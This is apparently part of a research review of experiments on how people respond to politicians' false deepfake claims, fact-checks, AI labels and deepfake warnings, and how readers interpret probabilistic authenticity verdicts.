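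Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, considered it premature to conclude that video resists denial, because half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants and people tend to find familiar information more believable.

In early 2024 they ran their own experiment in Germany with 182 people, 63% of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement attributed to the politician, which either called the clip a deepfake or apologized.

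The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. On the manipulation scale, 1 means "not technically manipulated", 4 means "undecided" and 7 means "technically manipulated".

| | Phelan, deepfake claim | Phelan, apology | Comey, deepfake claim | Comey, apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

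The deepfake claim gave politicians a lead of about 1.2 points in perceived leadership, or roughly one standard deviation. It also made participants more inclined to think a genuine clip was manipulated. Even after Phelan's supposed apology, participants were on average undecided about whether his clip was real. The slurred speech may have made them suspicious, because a badly made fake could sound similar.

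This experiment cannot show that lying helped the politicians, because no group saw a politician who stayed silent. Phelan scored 4.39 for leadership when he lied and 2.97 when he apologized, a difference of 1.42 points. The data fit equally well whether the lie raised his score, the apology lowered it, or both.

The apology probably did do some damage, since participants had seen the drunkenness only as an allegation and the apology acknowledged what the video showed. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that participants' belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage. A single question measures that belief imprecisely, so the true share may be larger. Still, most of the advantage seems to have come from something else, and a penalty for confessing is an obvious candidate.

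The researchers acknowledge the missing group. They chose an apology as the comparison because it was the customary response to incriminating video before deepfakes. That comparison is useful to an adviser deciding whether a politician caught on camera should confess or claim the video is a deepfake, and in this experiment the deepfake claim worked better. A checker needs to know whether a denial leaves the politician better off than the recording alone would, which the experiment doesn't show.

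### Fact-checks, true and false

In April 2021 Schiff and colleagues tested whether a fact-check could cancel the benefit of a denial. Some participants read about a scandal and then the uncertainty statement. Others also read a note with the finding, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that the politician "did make the comments as originally reported". Without the note, the denial raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the note, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than after silence, so the benefit seemed to disappear.

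This is weak evidence, because the gain without the fact-check was only 0.077. That is less than half the pooled gain for the same kind of statement, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about 9% of the time. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the result with the fact-check is compatible with a remaining gain of about 0.076, almost the same as the gain without it.

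A direct comparison of the two groups is somewhat more favourable to fact-checking. They differed by 0.089, which chance would produce about 5% of the time if the groups were of equal size. A fact-check probably helps, but the experiment cannot show whether it would cancel a gain of 0.17 or 0.21.

The test also favored the fact-checker, since the note was firm and immediate and the politician did not answer it. The researchers did not test a hedged finding such as "probably genuine", or a fact-check against the rallying statement.

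Fact-checks can also discredit genuine evidence. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults an authentic video of the European politician Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate programme. Some participants then read an invented fact-check. One version called the video misinformation, alleging that it contained inaccurate claims. Another called it a deepfake, alleging that AI had made Timmermans say things he never said and that the "climate lobby" had manipulated the video to hide the truth.

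Both versions of the fact-check made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 for credibility on a scale from 1 to 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the misinformation version and 3.78 after the deepfake version. In the main experiment, people who had read either version still found the video less credible after three days than people who had never read one. The fact-check also reduced credibility for participants who read it only at that point.

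The evidence for a lasting effect is slightly weaker than it appears. The comparison group that never saw a fact-check seems to have had only about 80 people. In the first survey, it also rated the video differently from another group that had not yet seen a fact-check, so some of the gap three days later may have existed from the start.

Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the misinformation accusation, but the two reduced trust in the video by similar amounts. On average, participants rated the credibility of the fact-checks at 3.65 out of 7, below the middle of the scale. People can evidently be sceptical of an accusation and still trust the video less because of it. Publishing a tentative suspicion will probably have some of the same effect, even on readers who notice that it is tentative.

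The deepfake accusation may have been rated lower because of its wording rather than because it involved a deepfake. In an earlier pretest, participants rated the two accusations almost equally, at 3.73 for misinformation and 3.69 for a deepfake. The researchers then worded the deepfake claim more strongly, and in the next pretest it scored 3.30, against 4.04 for the misinformation claim. Participants may have doubted the alleged plot by the climate lobby but found it believable that the video was a deepfake.

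Neither version changed support for the Green Deal. People have many reasons for their views on climate policy, so doubting one speech need not change them. In the first survey, the video lost the most credibility among people who thought climate change was urgent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People who disagreed with Timmermans may have had little trust in the video to begin with.

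Participants couldn't have known that the fact-check was invented, so the experiment also suggests how much harm an honest fact-checker could do by relying on a detector's false alarm. It didn't test whether a later correction would repair that harm.

### Why the video results disagree

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | American experiments | German experiment | Dutch experiment |
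|---|---|---|---|
| When | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 | By November 2022 |
| Who saw the video | 3,467 adults | 182 people, mostly students | 788 adults |
| What it showed | Offensive or embarrassing remarks | Slurred speeches | A climate policy speech |
| Source of the denial | The politician | The politician | A false fact-check |
| Comparison | No reply | An apology | No fact-check |
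| Result | No gain in support in three of four tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the other | Leadership rated 1.2 points higher out of 7 | Video less credible, policy views unchanged |

The comparison group probably explains much of the difference between the American and German results. If people punish a politician for admitting to drunkenness at work, a deepfake claim can do much better than an apology but no better than silence, and both results would be correct.

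One American result counts against this explanation. For written scandals, the uncertainty statement did 0.17 standard deviations better than silence but only 0.10 better than an apology. This suggests that apologising worked slightly better than staying silent, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. The offences also differ. An apology for an insult can repair some of the damage, whereas an apology for being drunk at work confirms a failing that directly concerns leadership, which the German participants had to rate.

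The date of an experiment could affect its results because people have learned more about deepfakes over time. In the American experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the only successful denial of video was in 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggested in 2024 that false deepfake claims may become more effective as awareness grows. But the 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it recruited participants through a different service.

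Awareness alone is unlikely to explain the German result. The uncertainty statement gained nothing against video in November 2022, and the German researchers used the same strategy a little over a year later. If timing explained the whole difference, the strategy would have gone in that year from useless to several times as effective as any denial of a written report in the American experiments. AI generators became widely available in the meantime, so some change is plausible, but a change that large is hard to believe.

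The samples differed in how much information participants could draw on. The German participants were unfamiliar with the politicians and could not vote for them, so the statement was most of what they knew about the person on screen. They were also judging slurred speech in what was presumably a foreign language for most of them. They are therefore a good sample for testing how people respond to a stranger's denial, but a poor one for predicting how voters respond to a politician they know.

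American voters sometimes doubt a genuine video before anyone has denied it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The experiments involved 5,724 people in fall 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Such doubt could help explain why denials of video gained so little in the American experiments, because some supporters in the comparison group, which saw no denial, may already have dismissed the clip, leaving fewer people to persuade.

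The Dutch experiment, which included a comparison group that saw no fact-check, found that a denial reduced the credibility of a genuine video, so video is not immune to denial. The difference from the American findings may lie in who made the denial, since an apparently neutral fact-checker has no obvious reason to lie and an embarrassed politician does. But the Dutch experiment measured credibility while the American research mainly measured support, and a voter can become less sure that a video is real without thinking any better of the person in it.

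The most recent data on denied video seem to date from early 2024, before realistic video generators became common. Since then, researchers have mostly tested whether fakes fool people. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of viewers were convinced that synthetic videos were real, and only 16.4% correctly identified a deepfake after watching it. People who accept fakes this readily may still trust most video, which would make a genuine recording harder to deny. However, the study did not test denials, and listeners have become worse at recognising real voices since 2021, which suggests that genuine audio may have become easier to deny.

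None of these experiments had a politician deny a sound recording without pictures, the kind of file that WITNESS's response force receives most often.

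## Experiments on AI labels and deepfake warnings

Labels and warnings from platforms and fact-checkers also influence which recordings people doubt. A specific warning identifies a particular file as fake, while a general warning only reminds viewers that deepfakes exist. An AI label such as "AI-generated" describes only how the file was made, though it resembles a specific warning.

A label may change what people think of the post that carries it, of posts without labels, and of genuine recordings. Some experiments showed participants only fakes, so they can measure how much a label protects people from a forgery but not how much it harms someone with a real recording.

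### Labels on fakes

The largest tests used only fakes. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Some posts had a small banner with a label under the image. After some unrelated tasks, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

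Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. About 59% of the people who saw no label would believe the claim more strongly than the average participant who saw one. Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, so a more visible one might have had a larger effect.

The researchers distinguished process labels, which describe how an image was made, from harm labels, which describe whether it could mislead. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Of the differences between labels, only the one between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant.

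The second experiment used more closely matched wordings, and the advantage of harm labels disappeared. The published averages imply that "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by about 0.23 on its own and "could mislead people" by about 0.21. A label with both statements lowered it by 0.34, less than the sum of the two.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" when they tested them on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. But the text under the "Misleading" label included a notice that the post contained AI-generated media, so the study compared an AI label with an AI label plus a warning.

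People therefore seem to treat a process label as a judgement about truth. Participants in the American experiments said that every label, including the ones only about AI, helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true. Every image was a misleading fake, so any loss of belief was an improvement, but the same loss would be harmful for a genuine photograph with a trivial AI edit. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how labels affect content that is not misleading.

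Disbelief did not always make people less willing to share. In both experiments, participants were about as willing to share the post with an "AI-Generated" label as without a label. The other three labels in the first experiment did make them less willing.

#### Specific warnings on fake videos

Warnings on video are stronger than a small banner, but they don't remove all of a fake's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments from the University of Bristol. In the first, 75 Americans read that a video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and then watched it. It showed a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

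Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The group with the warning averaged 0.87, and the group that could not hear the confession averaged −0.40. Of the 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake, 28 still said they thought him guilty because of what he said in it.

This may overstate how much a known fake influences people. Carter does not exist, and some participants may have called Carter guilty the way film viewers call a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule out that how they framed the task affected the results.

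A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, British participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake" made viewers less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had only read about the accident.

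The researchers suggest that a warning leaves people without an explanation of what happened. Nobody gave participants another culprit, so they may have kept blaming the only person named. If so, a fact-check that explains what really happened should work better than just saying "this is fake", although the experiments did not test such a fact-check.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The attack on her character made people less likely to blame the politician. The warning lowered blame more when she seemed credible, perhaps because she had less influence to lose once discredited. Even together, the warning and the attack removed only about half of the video's effect.

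The attack also did not change people's opinion of whether the video was a deepfake. A politician accused in a genuine recording could presumably weaken it in the same way, by smearing the witness without disputing that the recording is real. Spearing and colleagues could not test this because they showed no genuine video.

Fact-checks by journalists seem to have similar benefits. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage. This result also concerns only fakes, so it doesn't show what happens when a fact-checker wrongly calls a real scandal fake.

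### Posts without a label

When some posts carry a label, people may assume that the unlabeled ones have passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an implied authenticity effect. They showed each participant twelve Instagram-style posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with genuine press photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

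Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered the perceived authenticity of the picture that carried it by about five times as much. The gain was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the gain for AI images could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that the two gains differ.

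These numbers give a rough estimate of the effect when labels miss most fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on about a third of the deepfakes in their sample. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.09 and each unlabeled fake gains 0.011, average belief in fakes falls by about 0.02. Belief in genuine photographs rises by about the same amount. Both changes are small but in the right direction. The estimate assumes that the gain stays the same when labels cover a third of fakes rather than half, and that no genuine photographs are labeled, as in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

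An experiment that varied the truth of the claim and the origin of the image independently gave a less favourable result. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026). Half of the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and half of the images in each set were AI-generated. One group saw no labels, one saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares each labelled group with the unlabelled group.

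| Claim and image | Effect of labels on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | Lower |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, disbelieving posts that had one and trusting posts that did not. The intended benefit was small, with participants rejecting 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

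The third row matters most for disputes about real footage. Old footage with a false caption carries no AI label, and people who rely on labels become more willing to believe the caption.

The second row is more artificial because the researchers found too few true posts with AI images and had to rewrite captions to make some. Real examples do exist, such as the AI-made video in which JD Vance asked for "another chance", something he had really asked for.

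Participants who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw none, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing. For someone with no bias towards either answer, those scores mean about 58% and 59% correct. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that labels do harm, but it doesn't support the idea that they make people think harder about every post.

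Participants were also sceptical to begin with. Judging by the published figures, they believed only about four in ten of the true claims. A label that adds doubt therefore affects people who already reject many true claims.

The two experiments' results for genuine photographs with true captions are compatible, because the German study found a gain so small that the other study could have missed it. Labels on fakes probably help such photographs a little or not at all.

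### False warnings on genuine recordings

In the third group of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, two of every six human-made images wrongly carried an "AI-Generated" label. Belief in true claims shown with human-made images was not clearly lower in this group than in the group with only correct labels. But the comparison averaged the two mislabelled images with four unlabelled ones, which would have shrunk any effect on the mislabelled images to a third of its size.

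Clark and Lewandowsky tested a false warning on video more directly. In their second experiment, with 275 Americans in April 2023, some participants watched the John Carter deepfake and others watched the real video of an actor speaking the same words. Each participant saw either no warning, a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, which was false for the real video. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, and the share of participants who thought Carter guilty because of what the video showed.

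| Video and warning | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake | Guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Real, false specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
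| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

The false warning cut the share of participants who thought Carter guilty because of the real video by about 24 percentage points. It was less persuasive than the true warning, and about two thirds of participants still relied on the confession. A guilty official would still benefit from such a warning, without having to say anything himself.

The third experiment, with 223 British participants in September 2024, gave a more reassuring result. In the video, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that somebody had seen her eating a burger. A false deepfake warning on the real video lowered her average guilt rating from 2.00 to 1.56, a gap that chance could produce about 12% of the time. The average rating of whether the video was a deepfake barely changed, from −0.60 to −0.39. The same warning on the deepfake version did persuade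 people that it was fake, with an average rating of 0.76.

Participants seem to have checked the warning against what they could see. In the third experiment, among those who were warned before watching the deepfake and then called it one, 80% pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 20% mentioned the warning. Viewers who looked for defects in the real Amelia Palmer video presumably found few. The Carter video looked like secret filming in a bar, which may have given viewers more reason for suspicion.

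If so, false warnings do the most damage to blurred, compressed or badly lit recordings, which detectors also tend to flag wrongly. Viewers of Netanyahu's café video found many supposed defects once they were looking for them. Checking a video by eye will also protect people less as deepfakes lose their visible faults, because true and false warnings will then seem equally plausible.

The groups in these experiments were small, with 34 to 60 people each in all but the first, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But Hameleers and Marquart also found, in a larger Dutch sample, that a false fact-check lowered the credibility of a genuine video. The evidence suggests that a false "deepfake" finding from an apparently neutral source weakens real evidence, though not always and not completely.

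When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked which error was worse, 33.6% of participants chose an AI image without a label, 17.4% chose a human-made image wrongly labelled as AI, and 47.5% considered them equally bad. In earlier discussions with 18 people, a few were surprised that genuine images could get an AI label. Some reasoned that a wrongly labelled photograph would be easy to authenticate from other pictures of the same event, but a private recording is often the only record of an event.

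### General warnings

The Carter experiment suggests that even a general warning, which doesn't single out any recording, can make people rely less on real evidence. Participants who read the general warning before watching the video of Carter's genuine confession were no more likely to call it a deepfake than those who saw no warning. But they rated his guilt lower, at 1.49 compared with 2.18.

A survey that asks only "is this video real?" would miss that loss, which a politician needs when arguing that it is hard to tell what is true.

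General warnings lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 points for the real video, though the difference between those drops could be chance. If these figures are right, and a point of belief wrongly lost does as much harm as a point rightly lost does good, the warning does more good than harm only when more than about a third of such videos are fake. More than a third of the incriminating clips that reach a fact-checker may be fake, but the share among ordinary political footage is far lower.

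Larger experiments found that general warnings about deepfakes make people call real videos fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments run in 2020. Some participants read a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people seem to say things they never said.

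In the first experiment, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped copy. The warning raised the share of people who thought they had watched a deepfake from 24.2% to 35.4%. People could not tell the real recording from the copy with or without the warning, so it only made them more suspicious of both.

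The second experiment used only a genuine clip, from a 2002 debate in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. The researchers showed it to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. Those who saw the warning were more inclined to think the clip was fake, and the warning also affected which policies they associated with Romney.

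The researchers chose that clip because it was surprising, which gave viewers a reason to suspect a forgery. A warning would probably cast less doubt on a video of a politician repeating a familiar position. But the recordings that people have most reason to deny are usually surprising too, so the clip was a suitable test. Romney was an unusual Republican, and the researchers caution against applying the result to all politicians.

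These experiments and the Carter experiment gave different results on whether a general warning makes people call a real video fake. The Carter experiment had only 39 people in each of its two groups, but small numbers alone do not explain the difference. Ratings fell from 0.33 without the warning to −0.18 with it, and the margin of error allows only a very small rise. Participants in 2023 may already have known about deepfakes, so the warning added little to what they knew, whereas it was news to more people in 2020. A video of an official confessing to a bribe may also seem less like a forgery than one of a Republican defending abortion rights. Both sets of experiments nevertheless found that the warning made people rely less on a genuine recording.

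Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfake videos altogether. That is sound advice for a notice beside a particular recording, because viewers will apply the warning to that recording. The evidence does not cover school lessons that teach people how to check a clip.

Teaching may work better. A researcher who worked on a study of political deepfakes writes in the Conway Daily Sun that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians. However, researchers also have to show that such training does not lead people to reject more real clips.

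#### "At least one of these is fake"

A warning can also be accurate about a group of videos without identifying which one is fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 365 people in Britain five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, exactly one of which was a deepfake, and told them beforehand that at least one was fake.

Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone. Another 45% picked more than one video, and roughly a third picked a single genuine one, so nearly four in five people called at least one genuine video fake. Among those who picked just one, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about 2.6 times the rate for the average genuine video. These choices were better than guessing, but they are weak evidence that any particular clip is fake.

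The experiment cannot show how much of this the warning caused, because the researchers asked the two groups that saw no warning whether they had noticed anything "out of the ordinary" rather than which videos were fake. About a third of each group said yes, whether or not the set contained the deepfake. The phrase "at least one" may also have encouraged people to pick several.

President Macron gave this kind of warning about AI images of the French riots. If viewers choose as they did in this experiment, most of them will think such a warning applies to some real footage.

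### Real photographs that readers take for AI

Many people now suspect that images are AI-generated even without a warning. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes work by academics. The article came with either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI image, and with or without a line giving the picture's source. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

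Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. The likelihood ratio was 0.97, so readers' opinions gave almost no information about which image they had seen.

The 47.2% figure does not mean that nearly half of British readers firmly believed the photograph was fake, because participants had to answer yes or no, with no "unsure" option. Many had probably never considered whether it was fake before being asked, and people who guess will split about evenly. The result does show how easily readers will entertain the idea that a press photograph is synthetic, which is enough for a false denial to work.

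The experiment's closest equivalent to a label authenticating a real picture was a newspaper-style credit naming the agency and the photographer. The credit lowered the share of readers who called the photograph AI only to 42.9%, and chance would produce a drop that large about one time in ten. The AI label did little better on the synthetic image, which only 51.6% of readers shown the label identified as AI. Readers spent more than a minute and a half on the page on average, long enough to see a line under the picture, but many missed or forgot it.

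Readers who thought the image was AI-generated rated The Conversation's quality lower and were about ten percentage points less likely to want its newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Their suspicion may not have caused these differences, because the researchers did not assign it at random. People who already disliked the article or distrusted the site may have been more likely to call its photograph fake, and they chose whether to take the newsletter before anyone asked them about the image.

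Adena and colleagues tried to get around this by using the AI label, which they did assign at random. The label made people more likely to say that the synthetic image was AI, and the readers it persuaded rated the outlet lower. The effect on newsletter requests was too uncertain to judge. The lower ratings support the idea that suspicion itself does harm, but the label could have lowered them in other ways, for instance by making readers doubt the text. One participant wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Participants in the hit-and-run experiments who were warned about the video also distrusted the voiceover that introduced the witness.

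Doubt can therefore spread from an image to the material around it, a particular risk for a newsroom that publishes a genuine recording with a retouched still or an AI illustration. Labelling real pictures as authentic might counter this. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with news headlines in which adding "Verified" labels to some true stories removed the extra trust that unlabelled stories had gained from warnings on others. They suggest testing a label such as "Human-made" on images. The photographer's credit had only a small effect, so such a label would probably have to be much more noticeable. It would also make genuine recordings from unverified witnesses look more doubtful beside labelled ones.

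## How people read probabilities and machine verdicts

Most of the labels and warnings in those experiments told people flatly that a file was fake or AI-made. Checkers more often have a probability, which they report as a word such as "likely" or as a percentage. Readers then have to decide what to believe about the recording. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such words and numbers in climate forecasts, official statistics and forensic evidence. In more recent experiments, people see a machine's verdict and can change their minds.

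### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its uncertainty terms numerically: "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers for the same term varied widely and were usually closer to 50% than the panel intended.

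Other participants saw the numerical range printed beside the word. Their estimates were closer to the panel's, agreed better with one another, and differed more clearly between terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). The panel's reports already included a table translating the words into numbers, so the improvement came from putting the numbers in the sentence.

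Readers who take a probability phrase to mean something closer to 50% than the checker intended can doubt genuine recordings too much. A checker who sees a 5% chance that a recording is fake might call it "very unlikely" to be fake. A reader who takes that to mean 25% thinks a fake is five times as likely as the checker does. The same tendency makes "very likely fake" sound weaker than the checker meant, which helps forgers.

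In the 2009 experiment, the numbers readers assigned to probability words were also related to their political ideology and their views on climate change, so people could interpret a vague word to fit what they already thought. The benefit of printing the range did not depend on ideology. The experiment is some of the best available evidence on how people read probabilities when they care about the answer.

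Media authentication has no agreed scale like the IPCC's. When Hive called the Netanyahu video "likely to be AI-Generated" or Dubawa called the Oshiomhole clip "likely real", readers had no table defining the word. Their interpretations probably varied at least as much as those of the IPCC's readers. Adding a number would help only if it were a real probability, which a detector's percentage often isn't.

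### Trust after an admission of doubt

Checkers may worry that readers will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments used figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some people saw a figure with a numerical range, and others saw a statement in words that the figure was uncertain.

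Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty. With a phrase like "some uncertainty", readers have to guess how far off the figure could be, which a range shows them.

The finding is encouraging for fact-checkers, but authenticity differs from a statistic such as an unemployment rate. A slightly higher or lower rate means much the same thing, whereas a 70% chance that a recording is genuine leaves readers to choose between two opposite stories, and the person in the recording will promote one of them. Readers may also trust a fact-checker who admits uncertainty and still believe the recording less. The experiments measured trust in a figure and its source, so they don't show how much an honest "70%" would reduce belief in a genuine recording.

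### When weak support counts against a claim

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they report to a court. Many state a likelihood ratio rather than a probability of guilt. Britain's Association of Forensic Science Providers published a scale in 2009 for putting these ratios into words.

| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
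| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support |

On this scale, detectors rarely provide more than moderate support. A flag from the example detector has a ratio of 18, which is "moderate support" for a fake. A clean result from the same detector is 9.5 times as likely for a genuine file as for a fake one, which is "weak support" for authenticity. Yet that weak support should raise a reader's confidence that the recording is genuine from 50% to about 90%.

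Readers may treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence* (2013), by Martire, Kemp and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 494 and 411 people read about a theft trial with expert evidence of varying strength. People's beliefs changed much less than Bayes' rule would require. Those who read evidence weakly supporting guilt tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. The effect was stronger when the expert used words instead of numbers.

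*On the Interpretation of Likelihood Ratios in Forensic Science Evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) compared numbers, words, a table and a visual scale as ways to tell 404 people how strong a piece of evidence was. Numbers brought people's beliefs closest to what the expert intended and were least likely to produce the weak evidence effect.

One explanation is that people assume an expert will present the best evidence available. If that evidence is weak, they sensibly infer that the expert probably has nothing stronger and that the case is poor. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested this with a game in which a speaker chose which evidence to reveal. Weak evidence backfired among participants who expected the speaker to choose the strongest evidence.

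Readers may draw the same inference from a fact-check that reports "weak signs of authenticity". The checker may mean that the one available tool passed the file and that this is mildly reassuring. A reader may think that experts looked hard and found almost no evidence that the recording was real. The accurate finding would then make readers less likely to believe a genuine recording, and someone denying the recording could quote the fact-check accurately to support the denial.

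The effect may also favour the denier in a second way. In the 2013 experiments, weak evidence backfired only when it pointed towards guilt. If a recording shows misconduct, evidence that it is genuine points towards guilt, so "weak signs of authenticity" might backfire while "weak signs of AI", which point towards innocence, would not. This is a guess from mock trials, where participants may expect a prosecutor to have a strong case. Readers of a fact-check may not expect that, and none of these experiments tested recordings.

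### A percentage or a plain verdict

No published experiment seems to have shown people genuine recordings and varied the wording of a probabilistic verdict on them. The closest experiment used written health claims. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, showed 537 Americans one social media post each and asked how true it was on a scale from −10 to 10. An invented AI assistant then gave a verdict, and participants could revise their answers. Some saw a prediction that the claim was "true" or "false". Others saw a pie chart and a probability, which ranged from 60% to 95% for true claims and from 5% to 40% for false ones.

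The experiment found no significant difference in how much the percentage and the plain verdict changed opinions, but it could not show that their effects were equal. People who saw the percentage rated the assistant as more informative and were more willing to use it.

The size of the percentage seemed to matter only when the assistant leaned towards "true", where a higher percentage increased belief more. When it leaned towards "false", a claim rated 40% likely to be true lost about as much belief as one rated 5%. The researchers suggest that people read any lean towards "false" as simply "false". If people treat recordings the same way, "60% likely to be fake" could damage trust in a genuine recording almost as much as "95% likely to be fake".

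However, the two groups in that analysis, of 258 and 279 people, add up to everyone in the experiment, so it seems to include participants who saw no percentage. Including them would make any effect of the number harder to detect, so readers may have been less indifferent to the size of the percentage than the result suggests.

Verdicts of "false" also shifted people's beliefs more than verdicts of "true", by an average of 3.4 points compared with 1.8. Participants had found most of the posts believable at first, which left more room for their belief to fall. Likewise, when most viewers already accept a genuine recording, wrongly finding it fake can lower their belief far more than confirming it is real can raise it.

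One of Tang's participants said that 60% true and 40% false was "almost like a 50% 50%". How people act on an even split matters for inconclusive findings. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports which answer participants said they leaned towards when they could not decide, after a test with real and AI-generated images. Of those who had seen everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had seen special scenarios.

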